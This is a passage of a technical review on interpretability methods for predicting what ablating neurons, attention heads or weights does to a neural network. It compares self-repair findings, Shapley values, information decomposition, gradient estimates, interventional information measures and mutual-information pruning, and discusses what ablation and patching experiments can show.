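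Components often oppose each other even when no unit has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to reverse part of the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, yet it has the best-documented case of self-repair, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

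The dispute matters for prediction because an opposing neuron's activation follows the signal it counteracts, which shows up in recordings, while a backup that stays silent until something is missing leaves no trace in them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such a backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and even the effect of ablating it alone.

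In GPT-2 small, ablating the three heads that normally supply the correct name in the names task lowered the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads together raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. Ablating all eleven heads lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone.

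The best score computed from the intact model ranked a random backup above a random other head 66.5% of the time. A score based on how much a head's ablation effect grew after the three main heads were removed did so 94.1% of the time. The backups weren't completely inactive before the removal, which may be why the intact-model score did better than chance. The growth score requires knowing which heads to remove first, and it was much less accurate elsewhere, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 with measured repair across twelve tests on four mechanisms.

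### Effects too small to measure

All these comparisons assume that a unit's own effect can be measured. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra ablated groups of the model's 250,880 MLP neurons and measured the change in loss on its reasoning about school mathematics problems.

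To find the smallest detectable effect, Mishra made a sham change about as large as a rounding error, which gave a measurement floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The median effect of a single neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of that. Mishra also measured the effects on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings:

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
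| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. The sum was always negative, which would mean that removing the group improves the model, but the measured group effect was positive in 45 of the 50 cases. The group effect was typically about a tenth of the size of the sum.

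Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation between neurons, but cancellation alone would leave the signed sum equal to the group's effect. A change of sign requires interactions or measurement error, and a shared error is plausible because all 50 sums are negative. Each single-neuron effect is a difference from the intact model's loss, so an error of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in that baseline would be too small to notice in any one measurement but would add up to 2 × 10⁻³ over 100 neurons.

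Whatever the cause, no one can validate a predictor against effects that don't repeat. By the same calculation as for noisy scores in the previous section, even a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of at most √0.059, or about 0.24, for single neurons and √0.781, or about 0.88, for groups of 100. A correlation of 0.1 between information and single-neuron effects could therefore come from a useless predictor or a fairly good one. If Mishra is right that the rankings are noise, the true agreement is zero and the experiment can't distinguish between any two predictors.

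Higher precision or more data could reduce this limit, however. Mishra ran the models with 16-bit numbers, and using more bits should lower a floor that comes from rounding. If the agreement of 0.059 is real and the rest is sampling noise, about 37 times as much data in each half would raise the agreement to 0.7.

We can also infer little about the most important neurons from a median below the floor. When Mishra ablated the top 1% of neurons, ranked by estimated importance for the reasoning, the loss rose by 0.70. Ablating random groups of 1% to 10% of the neurons raised it by only 0.007 to 0.085. The ranking came from a gradient-based estimate, which had a rank correlation of 0.65 with actual ablation when tested on neurons from across the ranking. That was too low to pass Mishra's validation check, but far higher than would be possible if all single-neuron effects were noise. A predictor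 might therefore be testable on the neurons with the largest effects, even if the typical neuron's effect is too small to measure.

### The outcome used to score attention heads

Attention heads are large enough to measure individually, but Mishra found that their scores depend heavily on which outcome is used to score them. The experiment scored each head by how much mean ablation raised the loss on either the reasoning tokens or the final-answer tokens, then pruned the lowest-scoring heads (40 and 44 of 336 in two 1.5-billion-parameter models). Pruning by the answer scores left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower than pruning by the reasoning scores in one model (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points lower in the other (26.4 to 38.6).

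Mishra's explanation is that the answer already appears in the model's reasoning, so the model is almost certain to repeat it correctly whichever head is removed. In the first model, one head received 97% of the total score, and the ranking of the other heads was close to arbitrary. Kadir and colleagues' ablation scores had a similar weakness, because their models also gave the answer a probability close to 1.

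A control experiment suggests that certainty is only part of the problem. Mishra also scored the heads on the answer after deleting the reasoning from the prompt, which made the answer much harder to predict. Pruning by these scores was just as harmful, with results 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by scores on the reasoning. A model probably needs different heads to work out an answer than the ones that help it guess the answer directly.

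The evidence comes from one author and covers only small models and mathematics problems. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models rest on five repetitions each. Two 7-billion-parameter models had only three, and their results were inconclusive, with a loss of 20.5 points in one (−7.4 to 38.4) and −1.1 points in the other (−18.6 to 21.2). The neuron results come from a single model family.

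### Shapley values

A unit's effect depends on which other units are present, sometimes strongly in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once with the rest of the model running on the normal prompt and once with the rest running on an altered one. When the two prompts were almost identical, the two rankings of heads agreed closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.996. When the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15 on the names task in GPT-2 medium.

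Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over all contexts. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one by one in random order. The Shapley value of unit i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of [V(S and i) − V(S)],

where S is the set of units already present when i arrives, and V is the network's performance with only those units working. Suppose two units hold the same signal, and performance is 1 if the network works and 0 if it does not. If one copy is enough, whichever unit arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the network needs both, the unit that arrives last adds 1, and each value is again ½:

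| | V(neither) | V(A only) | V(B only) | V(both) | Cost of removing A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

With Shapley values, redundant units no longer score zero, and the scores add up to the performance of the whole network. But A has the same value in both networks, although removing it has no effect on performance in one and eliminates it in the other. The values also don't predict the effects of removing groups. If a network has three copies of a unit and any one is enough for full performance, each copy has a value of ⅓ and any two add up to ⅔, but removing two doesn't reduce performance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) raises a related objection to scores that average over contexts. In an example where three features work only in combination, each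 has a synergy of ½, but one family of pairwise scores gives ¼ and another gives 0.

The other drawback is that an exact calculation has to test every subset of units, so in practice researchers sample random orders of removal. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using mean ablation. A single order could require 17,216 tests of the network. To save time, they skipped the part of each order in which too few filters remained for the network to work, and stopped sampling filters once it was clear whether they belonged in the top 100. In a smaller network, this second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

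Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou report that their method identifies important filters better than common approaches based on activation patterns. The accuracy drops are good evidence that the values can identify groups of filters whose removal harms the network. But the values summarize thousands of ablations, so a researcher who has only recordings can't use them in place of ablation.

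### Splitting information into parts

Partial information decomposition, the division into unique, redundant and synergistic parts described earlier, can be computed from recordings alone. If a layer has two units, A and B, removing A takes away its unique information and the synergy, but the redundant information is still available from B. A unit that has a lot of information, all of it redundant, should therefore be safer to remove than expected from its mutual information alone.

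Co-information, an older measure, gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, so one can mask the other. Suppose M is 1 when two independent coin tosses both land heads and 0 otherwise. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that co-information shows only synergy in this case, while the decomposition shows both. With the original definition of redundancy, the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, while co-information gives only the net synergy of 0.19 bits.

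The amount of redundant information assigned to two independent tosses depends on the definition of redundancy, which is disputed. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) states that there was no generally accepted theory at the time for interactions of three or more variables. The number of parts also grows very fast as units are added. The original scheme has 4 parts for two units, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so researchers can't apply it to a layer of even modest width unless they first combine units into a few groups.

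When unit A is removed, a layer loses I(M; A | all other units in the layer) of its information about M. The same formula works for a group of units, so predicting the loss doesn't require the full decomposition. The loss is hard to estimate in a wide layer, but it doesn't depend on any definition of redundancy.

Neither quantity shows what later layers do with the information. In the example with two copies, the decomposition finds 1 bit of redundancy whether the network needs one copy or both, because the recordings are the same in both cases. For this reason, *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) argues that a decomposition of causes has to start from the results of interventions. Such a decomposition could distinguish the two cases, but it requires testing combinations of units, as Shapley values do, and the definition of redundancy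 remains ambiguous.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether partial information decomposition, which Amjad and colleagues suggested as a remedy, predicts the effects of ablation better than mutual information does.

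## Estimates that use weights, gradients or interventions

Someone who has an artificial network on her computer can read its weights, calculate how its output responds to small changes, and alter any unit, so she doesn't have to rely on recordings. Each of these methods gives an estimate of what removing a unit will do, and most take little compute. Mutual information is therefore useful for predicting the effect of removal only if it adds something these estimates lack.

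### Weight size and activation size

The simplest estimate is the size of the weights, which requires no data. Magnitude pruning removes the connections with the smallest absolute weights, or the units whose weights are smallest in total.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption behind this method. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so they removed connections, not units. They ranked the weights by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only slightly more than 25% of their weights.

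Two unrelated rankings would share 10%, so weight size does say something about importance. The true overlap may also be higher than 25%. Chen and colleagues had 6,000 test images, so accuracy could take only 6,001 different values, and a ranking of millions of weights must contain a huge number of ties. They acknowledge that the effect of a single weight is close to noise in larger networks. (Their overlaps for the lower tenths don't fit their own formula, whose ten results have to average 100%.)

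The results for groups of weights were clearer. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth of a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 6 points when applied to a random tenth and by 1 point when applied to the smallest tenth.

Weight size ignores how active the unit behind a connection is. Wanda, a pruning method for language models that Chen and colleagues summarise, multiplies the two:

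score = |w| · ‖x‖,

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations over the recorded inputs. Zeroing the weight changes the next unit's input by w·x on each recording, so the score is exactly the size of that change, taken over all the recordings. A weight of 2 on a unit whose activation is always 0.1 matters less to the next unit than a weight of 0.5 on a unit whose activation is always 3, though magnitude pruning would remove the second connection first.

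Unlike Venkatesh and colleagues' weighted information flow, Wanda's score doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations. But it only measures the unit's contribution to the next unit, not whether that next unit affects the output. It is also designed for zero ablation. A unit with a constant activation of 3 gets a high score, although mean-ablating it would change nothing.

### Gradients

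A gradient covers the rest of the way to the output. Let L(a) be the loss as a function of one unit's activation a, while the rest of the network computes as usual. If an ablation replaces a with a′, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · L′(a),

so the estimated effect is (a′ − a) · L′(a).

This formula multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. Engineers call it Taylor pruning when they use it to choose which units to remove, usually with a′ = 0. Interpretability researchers call it attribution patching when a′ is the unit's activation on another input. One backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, gives L′(a) for every unit in the network. The formula also works for other outcomes, such as the difference between two logits.

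Gradients can separate networks that recordings can't. Take two units A and B that both equal M, as in the four networks with identical recordings, and replace the thresholds with continuous functions so that gradients exist. These are the changes in the output when M is 1:

| How the network computes its output | Removing A, estimated | Removing A, actual | Removing both, estimated | Removing both, actual |
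|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The smaller of A + B and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The estimates for removing A alone are all correct, but those for removing both units are wrong in the last two networks because adding up single gradients leaves out the interaction between the units.

Saturation can make even the estimate for a single unit fail. Suppose a unit's activation a is 3 and the output is the smaller of a and 1. The output is 1, and small changes in a don't affect it, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. But zeroing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0. Adding second and higher derivatives wouldn't help, because they are also 0. The estimate can also be too large. If the output is ReLU(a − 2), the gradient is 1, so the estimated change is −3, but the output only falls from 1 to 0.

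Integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues used, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between the replacement value and the actual one. In the first example, the gradient is 1 at activations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0 at the other seven steps up to 3. The average is 0.3, which gives an estimated drop of 0.9. This takes ten forward and ten backward passes instead of one of each.

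In real models the plain gradient has done reasonably well, both in Guo and colleagues' ablations of features and in Mishra's ranking of neurons.

### What a recording adds to a gradient

None of these estimates involves M unless the researcher chooses an outcome that does. For the income network, let the outcome G be the average score for men minus the average score for women. If g is the gradient of a person's score and ā the unit's mean activation, the estimated effect of mean ablation is

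change in G ≈ [average of (ā − a) · g over men] − [average of (ā − a) · g over women].

If the gradient is the same for everyone, this simplifies to

change in G ≈ −g × (mean activation for men − mean activation for women).

The first factor is how strongly the network responds to the unit, which recordings of the unit don't contain. The second is an observational measure of how much the unit depends on sex. In the earlier invented network, where the activation was 4 for women and 6 for men and the score included 0.5*a*, the formula gives −0.5 × 2 = −1. The gap in average scores was 1, so mean ablation closes it.

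This formula correctly predicts the effect of removal in several counterexamples to the observational approach. If no later unit uses a unit's output, g is 0. If two units cancel each other, the formula predicts that removing one creates a gap. It gives opposite signs to a neuron that suppresses a bias and one that amplifies it.

The full version, with a different gradient for each person, can also detect a gate that carries no information about M. In the gate example, the output is ReLU(M + W), where W is 0 or −2 regardless of M. The output averages 0.5 when M is 1 and 0 when M is 0. Mean ablation closes this gap, and the estimate is exactly right if the gradient of ReLU at zero is taken to be zero, as is usual in software. Zero ablation doubles the gap to 1, but the estimated change is 0 because the gradient is zero whenever the gate is shut (W = −2).

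An observational measure is useful because it links the unit to M, but a researcher with access to the network can get both factors with little extra work.

### What each method costs

The costs depend mainly on how often the network has to run. For n units and N inputs, they are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information between M and each unit | N | 0 |
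| Weight size times activation size | N | 0 |
| First-order estimate | N, or 2N if the replacement values come from other inputs | N |
| Ablating each unit alone | (n + 1)N | 0 |
| Ablating each pair of units | about n²N/2 | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the first-order estimate takes about three or four times as long as recording the activations, regardless of the number of units. For the 250,880 neurons in Mishra's experiment and 1,000 inputs, it would take 1,000 backward passes and one or two thousand forward passes. Ablating each neuron alone would take about 251 million forward passes, and ablating each pair about 31 trillion. Rerunning only the layers after the ablated unit would save some of this work, but the first-order estimate would still take far less computation.

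The table includes only the compute needed to run the network. M-information flow also needs N forward passes, but in a wide layer its search over conditioning sets takes far more compute than a gradient.

### Information measured under intervention

Some information measures are defined by what happens when someone sets a unit, so they include the network's response by construction. Ay and Polani compare theirs to putting dye in a river and looking for the colour downstream. Information doesn't add up as water does, however, so they don't simply inject noise and measure how much arrives. They set the unit to values drawn from its own distribution. For a unit A, an output Y and another unit B, the information flow is

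I(A → Y | B̂) = Σ p(b) · I_b(A;Y),

where I_b(A;Y) is the mutual information between A and Y when the experimenter holds B at b and sets A at random. The hat on B marks a value that someone has set, not merely observed.

Janzing and colleagues' *causal strength*, from *Quantifying causal influences*, starts from a cut connection. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the connection as a communication channel and its causal strength as the damage done to the signal by cutting it. The receiver gets an independent random copy of A in place of the real one. Causal strength is the KL divergence from the resulting distribution to the original one, averaged over the states that occur in normal operation:

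C(A → Y) = Σ p(a,b) · D[p(y|a,b) ‖ p_cut(y|b)].

If A is the only input to Y, this quantity equals the ordinary mutual information between A and Y. Otherwise it is at least as large as their conditional mutual information given Y's other inputs. That conditional mutual information can be zero even if A has a strong effect on Y.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) defines a refined flow that stays closer to the observed distribution. It first groups together values of A that produce the same response in the receiver, whatever the other inputs are, and then measures the information between these groups and the output. If A has no effect on the receiver, all values of A fall in one group and the refined flow is zero, however closely A matches the output.

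The four networks with two copies of M, this time with their original thresholds, show how much this improves on observation. The mutual information between A and the output is 1 bit in each of them. The other values, also in bits, are:

| How the network computes its output | Loss if A is set to 0 | Loss if A is set to 1 | Loss if A is random | Information flow | Causal strength | Refined flow |
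|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B > 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A + B > 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Loss" means the output's loss of information about M.

All three measures distinguish a network that copies A from one that copies B, because they use the output's response to combinations of A and B that no recording contains. In the pair of networks from Ay and Polani, the second network copies A only when A and B agree. Information flow is 1 bit in the first network and 0.31 bits in the second, while causal strength is 1 bit in the first and 0.42 bits in the second. The two measures differ in the second network because causal strength averages over states that occur, in which A and B always agree.

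None of the three measures distinguishes the last two networks, though zero ablation has opposite effects on them. Setting A to 1 also has opposite effects, but the other way round, and setting A to a random value does the same damage to both. A measure that randomises the unit predicts the average effect over replacement values, so it shouldn't be expected to predict the effect of one particular value.

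The refined flow depends only on whether the receiver can distinguish two values of A, however small the difference they make. If the output always copies B, the refined flow from A is 0. If the output instead copies A once in every 10,000 times that A and B disagree, the refined flow jumps to 1 bit, although the information flow from A is still close to zero. In a trained network hardly any weight is exactly zero, so for most units the refined flow would probably equal the mutual information.

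Information flow and causal strength summarize the results of interventions, so they take at least as much computation as ablation and can't serve as a quicker way to predict its effects. Estimating either by trying k random values of each unit on each input takes about knN forward passes, plus the work of estimating information from the results. Both also measure how a unit transmits any signal, so a unit that passes on the brightness of a picture can have as high a flow as one that passes on its class. A researcher interested in M still has to measure how the unit depends on M.

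### Pruning by mutual information before retraining

Some pruning methods use mutual information, usually between neighbouring layers rather than between a unit and M. Their results test the measure only if they include the effect of pruning before the network was retrained.

Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, fed a trained network 5,000 samples of random noise instead of images. They measured the mutual information between each hidden unit and each unit in the layer before it, using 32 bins. They scored each hidden unit by the sum of these values and removed the units with the lowest scores. The paper describes no retraining. They tested 12 small, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

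Across these networks, the error rate rose less with the method than with magnitude pruning, random removal and three other methods, especially when few units were removed. The paper describes the improvement as marginal. The method underperformed on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which the paper attributes to the images being mostly zeros and so very unlike the noise. It also did worse in deeper networks. The paper reports two rank correlations between the method's scores and weight size, but some of the pairs are mathematically impossible, such as 0.5 on one measure and −0.15 on the other for the same layer, so it's unclear how far the method differs from magnitude pruning.

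Ferianc and colleagues call their method causal because they intervene on the network's input, but this doesn't separate units inside the network. If A and B are exact copies on every possible input, they are still copies when the input is noise, and the four networks still look the same. Effective information, the method they adapted, randomises the input to each layer separately. This makes A and B vary independently, which could have distinguished the four networks, but Ferianc and colleagues injected noise only at the start of the network. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Unstructured Pruning in Linear Networks Using Effective Information*, applied effective information to single connections.

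Amjad and colleagues also did no retraining in their cumulative ablations, but they didn't compare mutual information with weight size or gradients.

### What retraining hides

Retraining can make a poor ranking look good. In the network that needs A + B to exceed 1.5, removing A makes the output always 0, so accuracy falls to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores perfect accuracy, and retraining could easily make that change, so A would look useless if accuracy were measured only afterwards. Accuracy before retraining shows whether the network relies on A, while accuracy after retraining shows whether it can learn to do without A.

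When Chen and colleagues removed the largest tenth of the weights from a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, and stayed there after 20 epochs of retraining. Their abstract gives a much smaller permanent loss of 10% to 20%. When they removed any other tenth, the network recovered, sometimes to above its original accuracy. Within the largest tenth, only a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage when they removed it on its own. Accuracy after retraining would therefore show almost no difference between most choices of which weights to remove. The experiment has no estimates of random variation, and removing a tenth of the weights also reduces what the network can represent.

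*MINT* (2020) scores filters for pruning by the conditional mutual information between neighbouring layers. It reports results after one round of pruning and retraining, without a random or gradient baseline, so they can't show whether the scores predict the damage immediately after pruning.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, designed their method for retraining from the start. They prove that the next layer's activations can be reconstructed from the remaining units exactly when pruning preserves the mutual information between the two layers. The procedure works backwards from the output and treats each layer as follows:

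1. Rank the units by how well each one alone predicts the activations of the next layer.
2. Mask one unit and retrain the next layer to reproduce its old activations from the remaining units.
3. If the error returns to its original level, remove the unit. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat with the next unit, taking earlier removals into account.

When there are two copies of M, this procedure removes one and keeps the other, whichever threshold the network uses. A ranking of single units can't do this because it gives both copies the same score. However, the procedure by design does not consider whether the network currently needs both copies, so it predicts the effect of removal after retraining, not before.

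In *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, Westphal and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning, a second-order gradient method and two others, on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They write in the abstract that their method consistently outperforms state-of-the-art methods, but in the results section they claim only that it does at least as well as the others on most models. Their method was also the least likely to remove an entire layer, which makes a network untrainable.

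That last result affects how to interpret the others. Westphal and colleagues cite evidence that, for three methods that prune a network before training, shuffling the pruned weights within each layer hardly changed the final accuracy. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on how many weights each layer lost rather than which ones. If the same holds here, a method could outperform others by dividing the removals sensibly between layers, even if its ranking within each layer were no better than chance. Comparing it with a random baseline that has the same number of removals per layer would show whether this is the case.

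Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information*, also work backwards from the output, keeping the neurons that share the most information with those already kept in the layer above. They report better performance than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, and a greater speed-up. The speed-up comes from removing whole neurons instead of scattered weights, so it is not evidence of how well mutual information ranks the neurons.

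Newer comparisons haven't shown that mutual information is the best single guide to pruning. Rahman (2025), in *Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression*, pruned whole layers of BERT using 12 scores based on activations, mutual information, gradients, weights and attention, then fine-tuned the model. A combination of the scores beat each individual score on seven of nine text classification datasets. Rahman also warns that a layer with little information about the label may still compute something that later layers need. In Safaai and colleagues' image classifiers, information about the task was not the best guide to pruning either. More recently, *MI-PRUN* (2026) uses mutual information to prune large language models.

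As of October 2026, no one appears to have compared mutual information with weight size, gradients and a random order for ranking units within each layer of the same large network, with the effect of removal measured before retraining. Until someone does, there is no good reason to prefer mutual information to a gradient for predicting the effect of an ablation.

### Where observation is still useful

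Neuroscientists can't read a brain's weights or compute its gradients, so even a poor guide to where to stimulate may be much better than none. The relevant comparison is with choosing a site at random or from anatomy, not with methods that need weights or gradients.

Recordings still have two uses in an artificial network. They show which units overlap, unlike the gradient of a single unit, so they help predict what the network can relearn after pruning. They can also narrow down the candidates for ablation, especially when gradients are zero or unavailable, as in a network with hard thresholds.

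Screening can reject units that matter, and this is easy to overlook because nobody tests the rejected units. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 units, ablates the 100 with the most information about M, and finds 15 that affect the output's dependence on M. She has learned nothing about the other 900. If she also ablates a random 100 of those and none has an effect, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 25 of the 900 do. The rejected units could therefore still include more that matter than the 15 she found by screening, so she would have to test a larger sample before relying on the recordings to rule units out.

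## What an ablation study can establish

Researchers who test an observational measure usually treat the result of an ablation as the right answer. That result is exact, but it applies only to the inputs tested and the value that replaced the unit's activation. Suppose a researcher sets one unit's activation to zero in an image classifier, and accuracy on 10,000 test images falls from 80% to 78%. She has learned that zeroing the unit lowers accuracy on these images by 2 percentage points. No hidden common cause can explain the drop, because she set the activation herself.

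Papers often go further and conclude that the unit is necessary for the task, that it is sufficient, that it serves this task in particular, or that it carries information about the target variable M. If accuracy doesn't change, they may conclude that the unit is unimportant. Each of these conclusions needs at least one more experiment.

### The replacement value

The value that replaces a unit's activation can do damage of its own, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Let units A and B both equal M, a fair coin toss written 0 or 1. A later unit D computes |A − B|, and the output is B − 10D. Since A and B always agree in the intact network, D is always 0 and the output equals M. Replacing A's value creates a disagreement that D never meets in normal operation:

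| Value of A | Output if M = 0 | Output if M = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation (0) | 0 | −9 | 50 |
| Mean ablation (0.5) | −5 | −4 | 25 |
| Resample ablation (random 0 or 1) | 0 or −10 | 1 or −9 | 50 |

Deleting both A and D would not change the output at all, so the errors in the table come from the mismatch between the replacement value and B, not from the loss of information. The result also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. In every row the output still fully determines M, so measuring only the output's information about M would show no effect.

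Optimal ablation limits spoofing. Let f(x) be the intact network's output on input x, and f(x; a) its output when someone sets the unit to a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(f(x; a), f(x)),

where L is the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't beat the best constant. Resample ablation draws its values at random, so its expected loss is an average over the losses of different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Any harm beyond that of the best constant is therefore spoofing. But some spoofing can remain, as Li and Janson acknowledge. In the table the best constant is 0.5, which still causes an error of 25.

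Li and Janson compared the methods with counterfactual ablation on the names task in GPT-2 small. Counterfactual ablation gives a component the activation it has on the same sentence with different names, so the replacement conflicts less with the rest of the network. Its effects across attention heads and MLP layers had a rank correlation of 0.590 with those of zero ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation, 0.828 with resample ablation and 0.907 with optimal ablation.

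Optimal ablation takes more work, because no formula gives the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, and the resulting constant depends on the task. Optimal ablation estimates how well the network could do without the unit's information, which is the wrong quantity for some questions. An engineer who plans to prune a unit, for example, should use zero ablation, because the measured effect then includes any spoofing that the pruning will cause.

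### Necessity

Removing any large part of a network tends to do harm, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the task depends on that part more than on others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrects for this with a control. The study covers six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used gradient-based scores to pick the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples. They defined the task's circuit as the units that made the list on at least half of the examples. Then they ablated the circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit:

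necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit, necessity is 0.56.

The researchers also calculated a specificity gap. This is the accuracy that a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and two sizes of unit. The averages were:

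| Units | Scoring method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

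Zero and mean ablation led to the same conclusions here, although the two methods differed greatly in Li and Janson's experiment. One likely reason is that necessity and specificity are both differences between two ablations of the same type, so some of the spoofing cancels.

The control works less well for circuits of heads and MLP layers, because the random set can't always match the circuit's mix of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit that EAP-IG selects includes all 28 MLP layers, so none remain for the random set. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect how badly a transformer works without its MLP layers, whatever the task.

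A necessary group of units can also contain some that the network doesn't need. To identify them, a researcher can ablate every unit in the group except one. If accuracy is no higher than when the whole group is ablated, the network may not need the remaining unit, although that unit could still matter in combination with others.

### Sufficiency

A unit can be necessary or sufficient without being both. The earlier networks apply a threshold to the sum of A and B, two copies of M. With a threshold of 1.5, each copy is necessary, but neither is sufficient when the other is zeroed. With a threshold of 0.5, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

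To test whether a unit is sufficient, a researcher ablates all the others. The replacement values matter even more here, because most of the layer now has artificial activations. With the threshold of 1.5, A is insufficient if she sets B to 0 but sufficient if she sets B to 1. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation led to smaller circuits with lower loss than the older methods. A circuit may therefore look insufficient only because of the values the researcher gave the other units.

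Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, which tests a weaker kind of sufficiency. If the answer changes to match the other input, the component is sufficient to change the answer while everything else stays in place. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching and ablation can disagree completely, although many researchers treat them as evidence for the same claim.

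Khemais considers components, or "carriers", that each add something to a score, whose sign determines the answer. In a version of the example with two carriers, both are 1 on input P and −½ on input Q. The score is therefore 2 on P and −1 on Q. Intervening on one carrier while the network processes Q has these results:

| Intervention | Carrier's value | Score | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
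| None | −½ | −1 | |
| Patching from P | 1 | ½ | Yes |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −½ | No |
| Mean ablation | ¼ | −¼ | No |

Patching either carrier flips the answer, but zero-ablating either one does not. Patching changes the score by 1½, the difference between the carrier's values on the two inputs. Zero ablation changes it by ½, the carrier's value on the current input. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. If a carrier were −2 on both inputs, patching it would not change the score, while zero-ablating it would raise the score by 2.

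The disagreement comes from the replacement value, and it would also arise if the experimenter left the weights unchanged. Khemais presents it as a difference between changing activations and changing weights, because the paper's ablations edit the weights. But Khemais also proves that for a single component, deleting a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting it from its activations. In the trained networks, the results of the two methods differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

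Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a value by its key. A marker in the prompt shows whether the key is plain or in a fixed code. In one network, patching one MLP layer's output flipped the answer in 85% of cases, while ablating that layer's weights caused errors in 43%. This disagreement is milder than the one in the worked example, since the ablation did cause errors.

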